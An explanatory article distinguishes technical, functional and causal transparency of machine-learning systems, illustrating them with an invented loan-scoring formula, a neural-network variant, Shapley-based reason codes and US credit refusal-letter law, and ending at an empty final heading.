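# Technical, functional and causal transparency of machine-learning systems: what each discloses and whom it serves

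## The three levels of transparency, shown on one loan decision

Transparency in machine learning is the disclosure of information about a system to people who need to understand, check or challenge it. A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure calculated from past examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use machine-learning systems to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be about to deteriorate, and some American courts consult them before sentencing. Their use in these settings led to calls for transparency, because the people whose loans, treatment or liberty were at stake usually could not tell how the system worked, how often it was wrong or why it had produced their result.

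A disclosure can fill one of these gaps and leave the others open, so each kind needs its own name. Technical transparency is disclosure of the internal mechanism: the code, the architecture, the training procedure, the computation that runs inside the model, or its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Functional transparency is disclosure of what goes in, what comes out and how well the system performs, overall and for particular groups. Causal transparency is disclosure of which factors led the system to produce one particular output. None of the three levels ranks above the others, and a person may badly need one and have no use for the rest.

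### A refusal by 35 points

Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants with a formula:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

Income is measured in thousands and capped at 100, and years at the address are capped at 20. The lender approves anyone who scores 620 or more. The model's features, or input variables, are income, missed payments and years at the address, and their weights are 2, −40 and 5 respectively.

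A 26-year-old woman applies with an income of 30 thousand, two missed payments and one year at her address. Her score is 600 + 60 − 80 + 5 = 585, which is 35 points below the cutoff, so the lender refuses her.

For technical transparency, the lender would publish the formula with its two ceilings and its cut-off. It would also explain how it arrived at the weights, including which past borrowers' data it used, over what period and by what procedure. The model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough that anyone who can do the arithmetic can trace it from input to output without help.

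For functional transparency the lender could keep the formula to itself. It would name the three features, describe the output as a score with a cut-off, and report how the score has performed. Performance takes some care to measure, since a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Suppose this lender tested its score on 1,000 loans that it had made before it had any score at all, so that it knew how every one of them ended. The results, invented like the formula, are these:

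| Borrowers | Repaid, score 620 or more | Repaid, score below 620 | Defaulted, score 620 or more | Defaulted, score below 620 | Wrong refusals, as a share of those who repaid | Wrong approvals, as a share of those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 216 | 104 | 24 | 56 | 32.5% | 30% |
| 30 and over | 440 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 12% | 40% |
| All | 656 | 164 | 64 | 116 | 20% | 36% |

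The score classifies 772 of the 1,000 borrowers correctly. But it would have turned away one in five of those who went on to repay, and it makes this mistake far more often with young borrowers. A regulator looking for discrimination would start with this table. The formula alone would have given little reason to suspect discrimination, because it does not include age.

Causal transparency explains the decision about a single applicant. The lender might tell her that her two missed payments took 80 points off her score, and that with only one she would have reached 625 and got the loan. It could also tell her that an income of 47.5 thousand, or eight years at her address, would have brought her to exactly 620. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the output. All of them are true, and the lender chooses which one she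 hears. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes explanations of this kind as accounts of the reasoning behind one outcome, in everyday language that is meaningful to the people it affects. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opacity undermines people's autonomy by hiding the ways in which they could affect the result, which is a reason to want such explanations even from a system that is accurate and fair.

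### Which disclosure yields which

Anyone with the formula and the applicant's file can compute her score, her shortfall and all the counterfactuals above. With the formula and the repayment records of the 1,000 borrowers, they can rebuild the table and produce the same table for any other group the records identify. In that sense, full access includes the other two levels. But error rates depend on the borrowers as much as on the model. If a lender published its formula and withheld its records, outsiders could work out who gets refused but not how many of those people would have repaid.

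The formula cannot be derived from the table. A quite different formula, such as one that ignores missed payments and relies heavily on the address, could produce the same counts. The applicant also cannot find the reasons for her own refusal in the table. She can see that the score would have refused about a third of the people under 30 who repaid, but not whether she is one of those wrongly refused or what she would have to change to get the loan.

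This holds for summary figures, but not if the lender lets outsiders submit made-up applications and see the scores. Four applications would then be enough to recover this model's weights, if the investigator guesses that the formula is a weighted sum. An application with zero in every field returns 600. Changing one field at a time from there, one thousand of income returns 602, one missed payment returns 560, and one year at the address returns 605. A few more tries with large values would expose the ceilings. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the investigator needs many more applications and learns a little less. The answers can establish only the dividing line (2 × income − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years must be at least 20), and any rescaled version of the formula would draw the same line. An input-output disclosure can therefore reveal very little if the lender publishes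 only statistics, or nearly everything if it lets outsiders test the model.

The reasons given to applicants also reveal information about the model. A letter saying that two missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 80 points reveals a weight, and many such letters to different applicants reveal the formula. Lenders therefore have a motive to keep letters vague, apart from any wish to hide mistakes.

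In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc et al. (2023) examined the European Union's proposal for its AI Act and concluded that explanations cannot replace disclosure of the system itself. They argue that explanations prepared by someone else have technical limits and leave providers and public bodies free to adopt opaque practices, so disclosure is still necessary, though not sufficient. The loan case supports the claim that disclosure is necessary, because a lender that writes its own letters decides whether the applicant hears about her payments or her address, and only someone with the formula can check that what she heard was true.

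### When the formula is a neural network

All of this was easy because the model is a short sum. Suppose the lender replaces it with a neural network, which consists of many small units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple function to it, very often one that turns negative values into zero.

A single unit of this kind is enough to cause trouble. Let the new score be

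600 + 2 × income − 15 × max(0, 3 × missed payments − years at address)

where max(0, …) stands for the amount after the comma if it is positive and for zero otherwise. For the same applicant that amount is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, and she scores 600 + 60 − 75 = 585, exactly as before. How much of the 75-point loss comes from her missed payments? Without them she would have had 660, so apparently all of it. But with six years at her address she would also have had 660, so apparently all of it comes from her short residence. The two answers add up to 150 points for a loss of 75. A missed payment no longer has a fixed price, either. Her first cost her 30 points and her second 45, while a person with ten years at one address could miss two payments and lose nothing. Under the old formula each feature contributed its points whatever the others were, and the question of how much each one mattered had a single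 answer.

One unit is small enough to reason about on paper. A modest network with three features and two layers of 100 units each has 10,601 learned numbers, compared with seven in the lender's formula, including its ceilings and cut-off. Larger models can involve millions of features in what Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* calls a "complex web of dependent behaviours".

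Publishing all 10,601 numbers would be complete technical transparency and would let an expert follow the calculation for any applicant. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers the same kind of disclosure for a network that classifies images. She finds that an observer could trace every unit's response and predict the output, but would still not know why the network classified the image as it did or how much each unit contributed. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that networks often form general categories that do not correspond to individual weights. In his loan example, a network combines details of a person's history into something like "foolhardy". It rates an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as a bad risk, although the bank employee sees nothing unusual about the applicant. A useful explanation of that refusal would have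 to mention the category, which an expert could not find by reading the list of weights.

An expert with the network can still investigate the reasons for a decision by running it again with one missed payment instead of two and reading the new score, which is as good a counterfactual as the old formula gave. But the expert can no longer be sure that such trials add up to a general account. It is possible to try a great many combinations of three features, but with three hundred someone has to choose which to vary, and researchers have built separate methods to make that choice. These methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output generated afterwards by a method outside the model. A post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a share of the responsibility is called an attribution. LIME, a widely known method that Creel discusses, probes the model around a single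 case and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For the applicant, it would produce a formula that looks like the lender's original one but holds only for people much like her. Zednik warns that such approximations always risk oversimplifying and misrepresenting the model. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the output, and this was not a concern with the short formula.

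*The Glass Box Paradox* (2025), by the law professor Nita Farahany, gives a classroom example of a misleading explanation. A bank refuses a mortgage to an imaginary software engineer, Sarah, and its letter cites late payments (40%), high use of available credit (30%) and a short credit history (30%). Sarah has never paid late, uses a tenth of her credit and has borrowed for ten years. The percentages are a reconstruction made after the decision. The network had based the refusal on where she shopped, her postcode and her browsing, which resembled those of people who defaulted. The letter reads like a causal disclosure, but acting on it would not help her get the mortgage.

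### The audiences

A disclosure about the loan decision can have several audiences. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should specify to whom, and they list six roles around any machine-learning system. Creators own or build the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by the decisions, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training. Examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles, and job titles don't reliably show which. In the paper's loan scenario, the employee who tells the applicant the outcome is only an operator, because more senior staff set the rule that turns a score into a refusal.

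A slightly different grouping suits the comparison of disclosures. It renames Tomsett's decision-subjects "affected people", meaning anyone the system's output helps to make a decision about, whether or not they use the system. It also separates the developer that built the system from the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. A lender may be both, or may buy its score from a supplier and know little more than its customers do about how the score works.

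| Audience | In the loan case | What they would ask | Level that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The applicant | Why did I not get the loan, and what would change that? | Causal |
| Professional users | The deployer's staff | What does 585 mean, and how far can I rely on it? | Functional, plus causal in a disputed case |
| Developers | The lender's engineers or its supplier | What must we alter to cut wrong refusals of the young? | Technical |
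| Regulators and courts | The financial regulator, an ombudsman, a judge | Does the score discriminate? Was this refusal lawful? | Functional for the pattern, causal for the single case, technical to check both |
| Auditors and outside investigators | A consultancy, a newspaper, a university group | Do the lender's own figures hold up? | Technical, or freedom to submit test applications |
| The public | Past borrowers and future ones | Should lenders use this score at all? | Functional |

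The last column is a starting point, and parts of it are open to argument. Zednik arrives at a related matching using David Marr's idea that explaining a system such as human vision means answering different questions at different levels of analysis: what the system does and why, how it does it, and where in the hardware the steps take place. In Zednik's loan system, a bank teller needs answers about *what*, including whether to type a date of birth with the year first. The back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. Regulators and applicants ask *why*, and a regulator in particular must be able to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Engineers ask *how*, because they have to change the system. *Where* also matters mostly to engineers, although an applicant may care which country her data is stored in. One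 odd consequence, Zednik points out, is that several of these people become better informed by "looking out" at the world the system learned from, and gain nothing from looking inside the system.

Courts also expect an account of how a decision was made. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) compares a doctor and an AI system that misdiagnose the same patient. A wrong diagnosis does not prove that the doctor breached a duty, so a court judges the doctor's explanation of the decision. It will want a similar explanation of the AI system's decision, and the paper leaves open whether anyone can provide one.

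The audiences' interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that she will game the system. An applicant who knew that the formula above gives five points for every year at an address might be tempted to overstate how long she has lived there. Data-subjects, such as past borrowers, may want to know before they ask the lender to delete their records that the deletion will not change a neural network's behavior until someone retrains it.

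Much of the information published for transparency does not help its intended audience. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), who study AI in government services, argue that, in practice, transparency mostly produces technical objects that the public finds hard to understand and cannot act on. According to *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), even with perfect information about a model's strengths, weaknesses and internals, making explanations comprehensible to such different groups would remain an unsolved problem.

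### Where the division comes from

The three levels gather up distinctions that several authors drew for purposes of their own, and the vocabulary collides badly.

The most influential of these comes from law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, examined what European data-protection law entitles people to and found that writers were conflating different kinds of explanation. They separated explanations of "system functionality" (a system's general logic, purpose and foreseeable consequences) from explanations of "specific decisions" (the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result). They also separated explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A credit-scoring company can tell a customer in advance what types of data it considers and what lenders do with the score. Wachter and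 her colleagues argue that it can tell her which data counted in her case, and with what weight, only after the decision, because the rationale cannot exist before the decision does.

They allow an exception where a company fully discloses a simple or linear model, because people can then in principle predict the reasons beforehand. The lender's formula is such a model, so the applicant could have worked out for herself that she would fall 35 points short and why. Whether people can know the reasons before a decision or only after it therefore depends on the kind of model, and predicting them gets harder as models grow more complex.

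"Specific decisions" corresponds closely to causal transparency. "System functionality" is broader than functional transparency. Wachter and colleagues' examples of it include decision trees and classification structures, which are parts of the mechanism, but not error rates. The category is worth splitting because a lender can publish its decision tree without its error rates, or the reverse, and the two disclosures would serve different people.

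The word "functional" can cause confusion. Creel uses "functional transparency" to mean knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. She distinguishes it from structural transparency, knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, and run transparency, knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. In the loan example, someone has functional transparency if they know that the score is a weighted sum with two ceilings, and structural transparency if they understand the lender's actual code, including any mistake in how it applies a ceiling. As evidence that such mistakes matter, Creel cites cosmologists who implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found unknown coding errors. Only run transparency would reveal that a clerk had entered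 one of the applicant's missed payments twice, because that error is in neither the algorithm nor the code. The applicant's correct score was therefore 625, and the lender should have approved her.

Creel stresses that each of her three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. All of them fall under technical transparency in the three-level division, though a record of a particular run is also the best possible evidence for a causal account of that run's decision.

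*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) uses "functional" for the inner workings of a system in general. It contrasts this with "outward" transparency, which is honesty towards users and the public about such matters as what a system is for, how accurate it is and whether they are talking to a machine. Walmsley's outward transparency therefore includes performance figures, while his functional transparency covers what the three-level division calls technical and causal. Within functional transparency, he distinguishes explaining a system in general ("type") from explaining one output ("token"). As with the loan formula, the first can provide the second: a satisfactory account of how a system assigns scores, together with a person's answers to its questions, explains her score. Walmsley also notes that a token explanation is possible without a type explanation.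 If a person had extreme values on a handful of important measures, one could explain her score without a complete theory of the system, which is roughly what post-hoc explanation is meant to achieve.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* classifies obstacles to transparency rather than kinds of disclosure. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, summarizes her three sources of opacity as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people use them. The scheme is useful because the remedies differ. A lender that keeps its formula secret can publish it. An applicant who cannot read a formula needs a plain-language letter or someone to help her. If the lender has switched to a network with thousands of weights, publication and education together do not remove the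 third obstacle. Creel deliberately limits her analysis to opacity that remains even for skilled and knowledgeable people, which excludes most of what troubles an ordinary applicant.

Farahany comes closest to using the three levels as a set. In the story of Sarah, the bank offers her three "windows", for process, technical and outcome transparency. The technical window gives the size and type of the network, and the outcome window gives the reasons for the refusal. The process window discloses little more than that an AI system handled her data, so the scheme has no place for performance figures. Other papers use the labels differently. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) uses "technical transparency" for making a program public. *Three Levels of AI Transparency* (Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz, 2023) divides transparency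 into that of the algorithm, of the user's interaction with it, and of its place in society. Anyone who finds one of these terms in a statute or a company report should check which meaning is intended before relying on it.

### Causes of the score and causes of default

The word "causal" can be misread as a claim about why borrowers default. The applicant's one year at her address helped to cause her score, because the formula includes length of residence and a different value would have produced a different number. That does not mean short residence causes default. People who move often may also be more likely to lose jobs or separate from partners, and those events may be what causes them to default. The lender's model would predict about as well either way. An explanation of the score can therefore describe the model accurately even if the model does not capture, or gets wrong, why borrowers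 default.

Confusing functional with causal transparency can lead to bad advice. Suppose the applicant learns that an income of 47.5 thousand would have won her the loan. If she takes a job that pays this much in another city and moves house, her years at the address fall to zero, and she scores 600 + 95 − 80 + 0 = 615. The lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, where income can change while everything else stays fixed, but in her life raising her income also changed her years at the address.

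The same gap can hide discrimination. Age is not a feature, so changing the applicant's recorded age would not alter her score, and a lender could truthfully write that age played no part. Yet a 26-year-old who left home at 21 can have at most five years at her own address, worth 25 points, while a settled 50-year-old can get the full 100. Age therefore affects the score from outside the model, by limiting how long an applicant can have lived at her own address. No explanation of a single refusal would reveal this effect, but an expert with the formula and the records could test whether it accounts for the difference between 32.5 and 12 per cent in the table by recomputing the scores without the address term.

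Zednik retells an old, probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It labelled its pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting the weather, because the friendly tanks happened to have all been photographed in sunshine. For Zednik, a full answer to a *why* question must connect the system's behaviour to a real regularity outside it. Causal transparency, as defined above, does not require that connection, so an applicant can learn exactly what changed her score without learning whether it should have.

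Some authors use causal terms only for this outer question. Facchini and Termine speak of "causal opacity" when a system used in science cannot reconstruct the chain of causes behind the phenomenon it predicts. *The causal transparency framework* (Marko, Neagu and Anand, 2026) compares the pathways a model implies with the causal structure that theory predicts, and flags divergences that may conceal the influence of demographic characteristics. The method generates hypotheses and does not validate causal claims. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) goes further and argues that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on openness about an algorithm's workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. By that standard, the letter about two missed payments is incomplete. The lender would still owe the applicant some evidence that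 people with two missed payments, an income of 30 thousand and a recent change of address default more often, and the nearest thing to such evidence is in the repayment records.

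## Credit refusal letters in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when loan officers and simple points tables made most of the decisions. The duty stayed the same when some lenders moved to machine-learning models, so they had to find a way to get true and usable reasons from models that were not designed to provide them.

### What a refusal letter must contain

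Lenders' duty to explain refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the duty to amendments Congress passed in 1976. Legislators expected that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less likely to discriminate. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that applicants could improve their finances or correct errors. Both aims depend on the reasons being true, since a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on sex or race.

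Regulation B implements the statute. The Dodd-Frank Act transferred responsibility for the regulation from the Federal Reserve to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Under the regulation's section on notices, the statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

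The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan (the agency's example is the age of a car). If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

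An older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, covers refusals based on outside information, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must disclose that it used such information, any credit score it relied on, and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). The applicant can ask for a free copy of the file and dispute mistakes in it. The CFPB does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the principal reasons, because they explain the credit bureau's score and the lender may have had other grounds for its refusal.

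The applicant in the loan example, who fell 35 points short, might therefore receive a letter that reads only "missed payments, income, length of residence", with no points, cut-off or counterfactual. If a clerk had entered one of her missed payments twice, the words "missed payments" would give her a reason to check. She could also pay her bills on time for a while and apply again, although she would have to guess how long to wait. She could hardly show discrimination from the letter, because it contains nothing about how the lender treated anyone else.

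### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms for credit decisions still have the full duty to give accurate reasons. It follows that a lender unable to work out why its model refused an applicant cannot lawfully refuse her on the basis of the model's output.

Regulation B includes sample letters, and under its Appendix C, a lender that uses them properly satisfies the duty to give reasons. The sample refusal letter has a checklist of common grounds, and lenders may be tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), released in 2023 and published in the Federal Register the next year, states that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the checklist if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for refusal. In Farahany's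 story of Sarah, whose bank blamed late payments she had never made, the bank would have had to write in the actual reasons, which were her shopping habits and postcode.

Neither circular is still in force, because both were among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on May 12, 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the later one. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn texts in court.

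As Shanklin and colleagues point out, withdrawing the circulars did not affect the statute or the official interpretation of Regulation B. The official interpretation requires lenders to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and most of what the circulars told lenders follows from that requirement. However, applicants no longer have an agency that publicly applies it to machine learning.

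A final rule of April 22, 2026, in effect since July 21, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The duty to give reasons for a refusal remains, as does the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently.

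The change matters more for functional than for causal transparency. A table of wrong refusals by group, like the one for the invented lender, is the natural way to show disparate impact, though race or sex would make a clearer case than age, which ECOA allows some scoring systems to consider. If the CFPB's reading holds, such a table would no longer be enough on its own to show a breach of ECOA. The individual's refusal letter keeps its full legal force, but it was never much use for detecting a pattern.

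### Reasons from a points-based score

To identify the principal reasons, a lender has to measure how many points the applicant lost on each feature relative to a baseline. The CFPB accepts as a baseline either the average points on each feature among people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average among all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. In practice, lenders commonly set the baseline at or near the maximum, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo.

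The loan example shows how much this choice can matter. The best possible applicant has an income of 100 thousand, no missed payments and 20 years at one address, and scores 900. Suppose that the average applicant has an income of 45 thousand, half a missed payment and six years at the address, and so scores 700. The refused applicant's losses are then as follows:

| Feature | Her value | Points lost against the best possible applicant | Points lost against the average applicant |
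|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 thousand | 2 × 70 = 140 | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 1.5 = 60 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 × 19 = 95 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Total | Score 585 | 315 | 115 |

Compared with the best possible applicant, her main reasons for refusal are income, then address, then missed payments. Compared with the average applicant, they are missed payments, then income, then address. Both columns use the same formula, file and decision, and the arithmetic is correct in both. But if the lender lists only two reasons, a letter that compares her with the best possible applicant will omit her missed payments. She would then have no prompt to look for the clerk's error and would not learn that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan.

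Income comes first in one column because it carries the most points in the formula, up to 200, and nearly everyone falls well short of that maximum, so many refused applicants would get much the same letter. The average baseline shows what is unusual about this applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the pass mark. They argue that a refusal letter explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and that an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where she fell short of the pass mark, which may be well below a perfect score.

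### Reasons from a machine-learning model

With a weighted sum, the only choice is the baseline. The neural-network unit in the loan example added a second problem, because either missed payments or a short residence could account for the whole 75-point loss.

The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In a credit model the features take the place of the members, and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The share of feature k is

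φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in group S, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain feature k, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the model's score for a hybrid person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for all the others. The second bracket is the change in score when feature k also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S have switched before k if the features switch one at a time in random order. With three features, the weight is one third when neither or both of the others have switched, and one sixth for each case where only one has. The shares add up to the whole difference, and for a weighted sum they equal the simple losses in the table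 above.

The network's score is 600 + 2 × income − 15 × max(0, 3 × missed payments − years at address), with income in thousands. A baseline person with an income of 45 thousand, no missed payments and six years at the address scores 690, which is 105 points more than the applicant's 585. We can divide this difference among the three inputs by changing the baseline values to the applicant's one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. Changing income lowers the score by 30 points in any order. Of the other two inputs, whichever changes first has no effect, because six years at the address offset two missed payments, and a shorter stay carries no penalty without missed payments. Whichever changes second lowers the score by 75 points, so each averages 37.5.

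If the baseline person has lived at the address for three years instead of six, the score is still 690, but the time at the address no longer offsets two missed payments. If the payments switch first, the score falls by 45 points, and switching the address then lowers it by another 30. If the address switches first, the score again doesn't change, and switching the payments then lowers it by 75. The average reductions are 60 points for missed payments and 15 for the address. Both baseline people score 690 and would have got the loan, but the address ties for the main reason when the baseline is six years and comes last when it is three.

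Nair and colleagues proposed this procedure for refusal letters, calling it Baseline Shapley, and Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it. SHAP, a better-known method, averages over the values that many people have for the missing features, whereas Baseline Shapley takes them all from one reference person. Baseline Shapley therefore needs less computation, but the number of hybrid people still doubles with every feature and exceeds a million at 20 features.

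The paper's demonstration uses 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features, and a neural network constrained so that, for instance, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 25 per cent. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the baseline person. Two of the features counted recent credit inquiries over different periods, and the method at first attributed 31 per cent of the gap in risk to one and 6 per cent to the other. Because the two overlapped so much, the researchers merged them, and merged other similar features too. The refusal letter was then easy to write, because the applicant's short credit history accounted for 59 per cent of the gap and inquiries for 36 per cent.

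But splitting a joint effect can keep its causes out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to her risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Overdue debts add 3 units on their own, and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 units to each half of the pair, so a letter with two reasons would list overdue debts and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would have removed all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's figure for her use of credit was wrong, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

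Ranking features by what each would change on its own fails in the opposite case, where a model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one factor then changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes support a baseline near the pass mark but do not determine how a lender should divide joint effects.

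### When the methods disagree

Shapley values are one of several families of attribution methods, and data scientists usually run more than one method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, mostly to understand models and explain them to managers and customers. Twenty-one had often found that two methods explained the same prediction in conflicting ways. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial, while another showed it counting against the denial.

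To measure the conflict, the researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on several datasets, and compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. The methods disagreed more on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on a set of criminal-justice records with seven. The researchers suspect that the number of features explains the difference, since more features allow more possible rankings. If so, lenders whose models have hundreds of features can expect more disagreement. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

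In a second study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods need not agree, because they measure different things. LIME describes how the score would change in the applicant's immediate neighbourhood, while a Shapley value divides up her distance from a baseline that may be far away. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal letters on this ground. But an applicant who receives only the result cannot tell which of these the lender measured, because the words "income, length of residence" look the same either way.

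### When the lender writes the explanation

A lender that wants to improve its model has every reason to choose the most informative explanation method, but its interests change when the explanation goes to someone who may sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings, and uses a loan refusal as its standard example of an adversarial one. The applicant might use the explanation to contest the decision, so the lender benefits from giving her one she cannot contest.

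A lender has plenty of room to choose how it explains a refusal, because it selects the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the people with whom to compare the applicant. In a small artificial example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with her own group and then with everyone, and nearly all of the responsibility moved from one feature to another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions but could have quite different explanations even where they agreed. Counterfactual explanations leave just as much choice, since each person in the German loan data had more than 100 of them under an ordinary black-box model.

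Bordt and colleagues' main point is that a lender can get a convenient answer without dishonesty, merely by choosing among respectable explanation methods. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make explanations misleading. Nobody could prove the lender's chosen explanation wrong, because a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that the lender could misreport. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the explanations, since even checking that an explanation relates to the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can test it directly for discrimination. This is sound advice for a regulator, but it does not help the refused applicant, who cannot query the model.

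Bordt and colleagues had European law in mind. American rules narrow the choice of baseline because the official interpretation describes acceptable ones, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows that much freedom remains. Sudjianto, who was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a model made of many small decision trees and refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They then explained the refusals with Shapley values, using two baselines drawn from people who had only just passed, a group that appears in one of the CFPB's own examples. One baseline was a random sample of that group, and the other consisted of the members most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between them changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model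 with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written themselves, changed it for only about 7 per cent, so errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of baseline.

In the most extreme case, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, which used just as much of its credit on average but was less often overdue, the overdue account was by far the largest reason. When the comparison was with the similar applicants, who had all been overdue at some point but used only 27 per cent of their credit, the largest reason was heavy use of credit. Either letter would have been accurate, but the first would have led the applicant to deal with overdue debts and the second to pay down a balance.

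*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) separates faithfulness from informativeness, which requires an explanation to contain something that the prediction itself does not. A letter listing all three features of the invented lender's formula would be faithful, but it would only repeat information from the application form. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that counterfactual explanations state the conditions under which their advice holds. Its sample card, based on old German data, is for a young applicant without a checking account. The advice holds as long as the applicant does not open one and has savings above 100 marks. In the loan example, such a card would have stated that an income of 47.5 thousand was enough only if the applicant did not move.

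### Useful and lawful, but not complete

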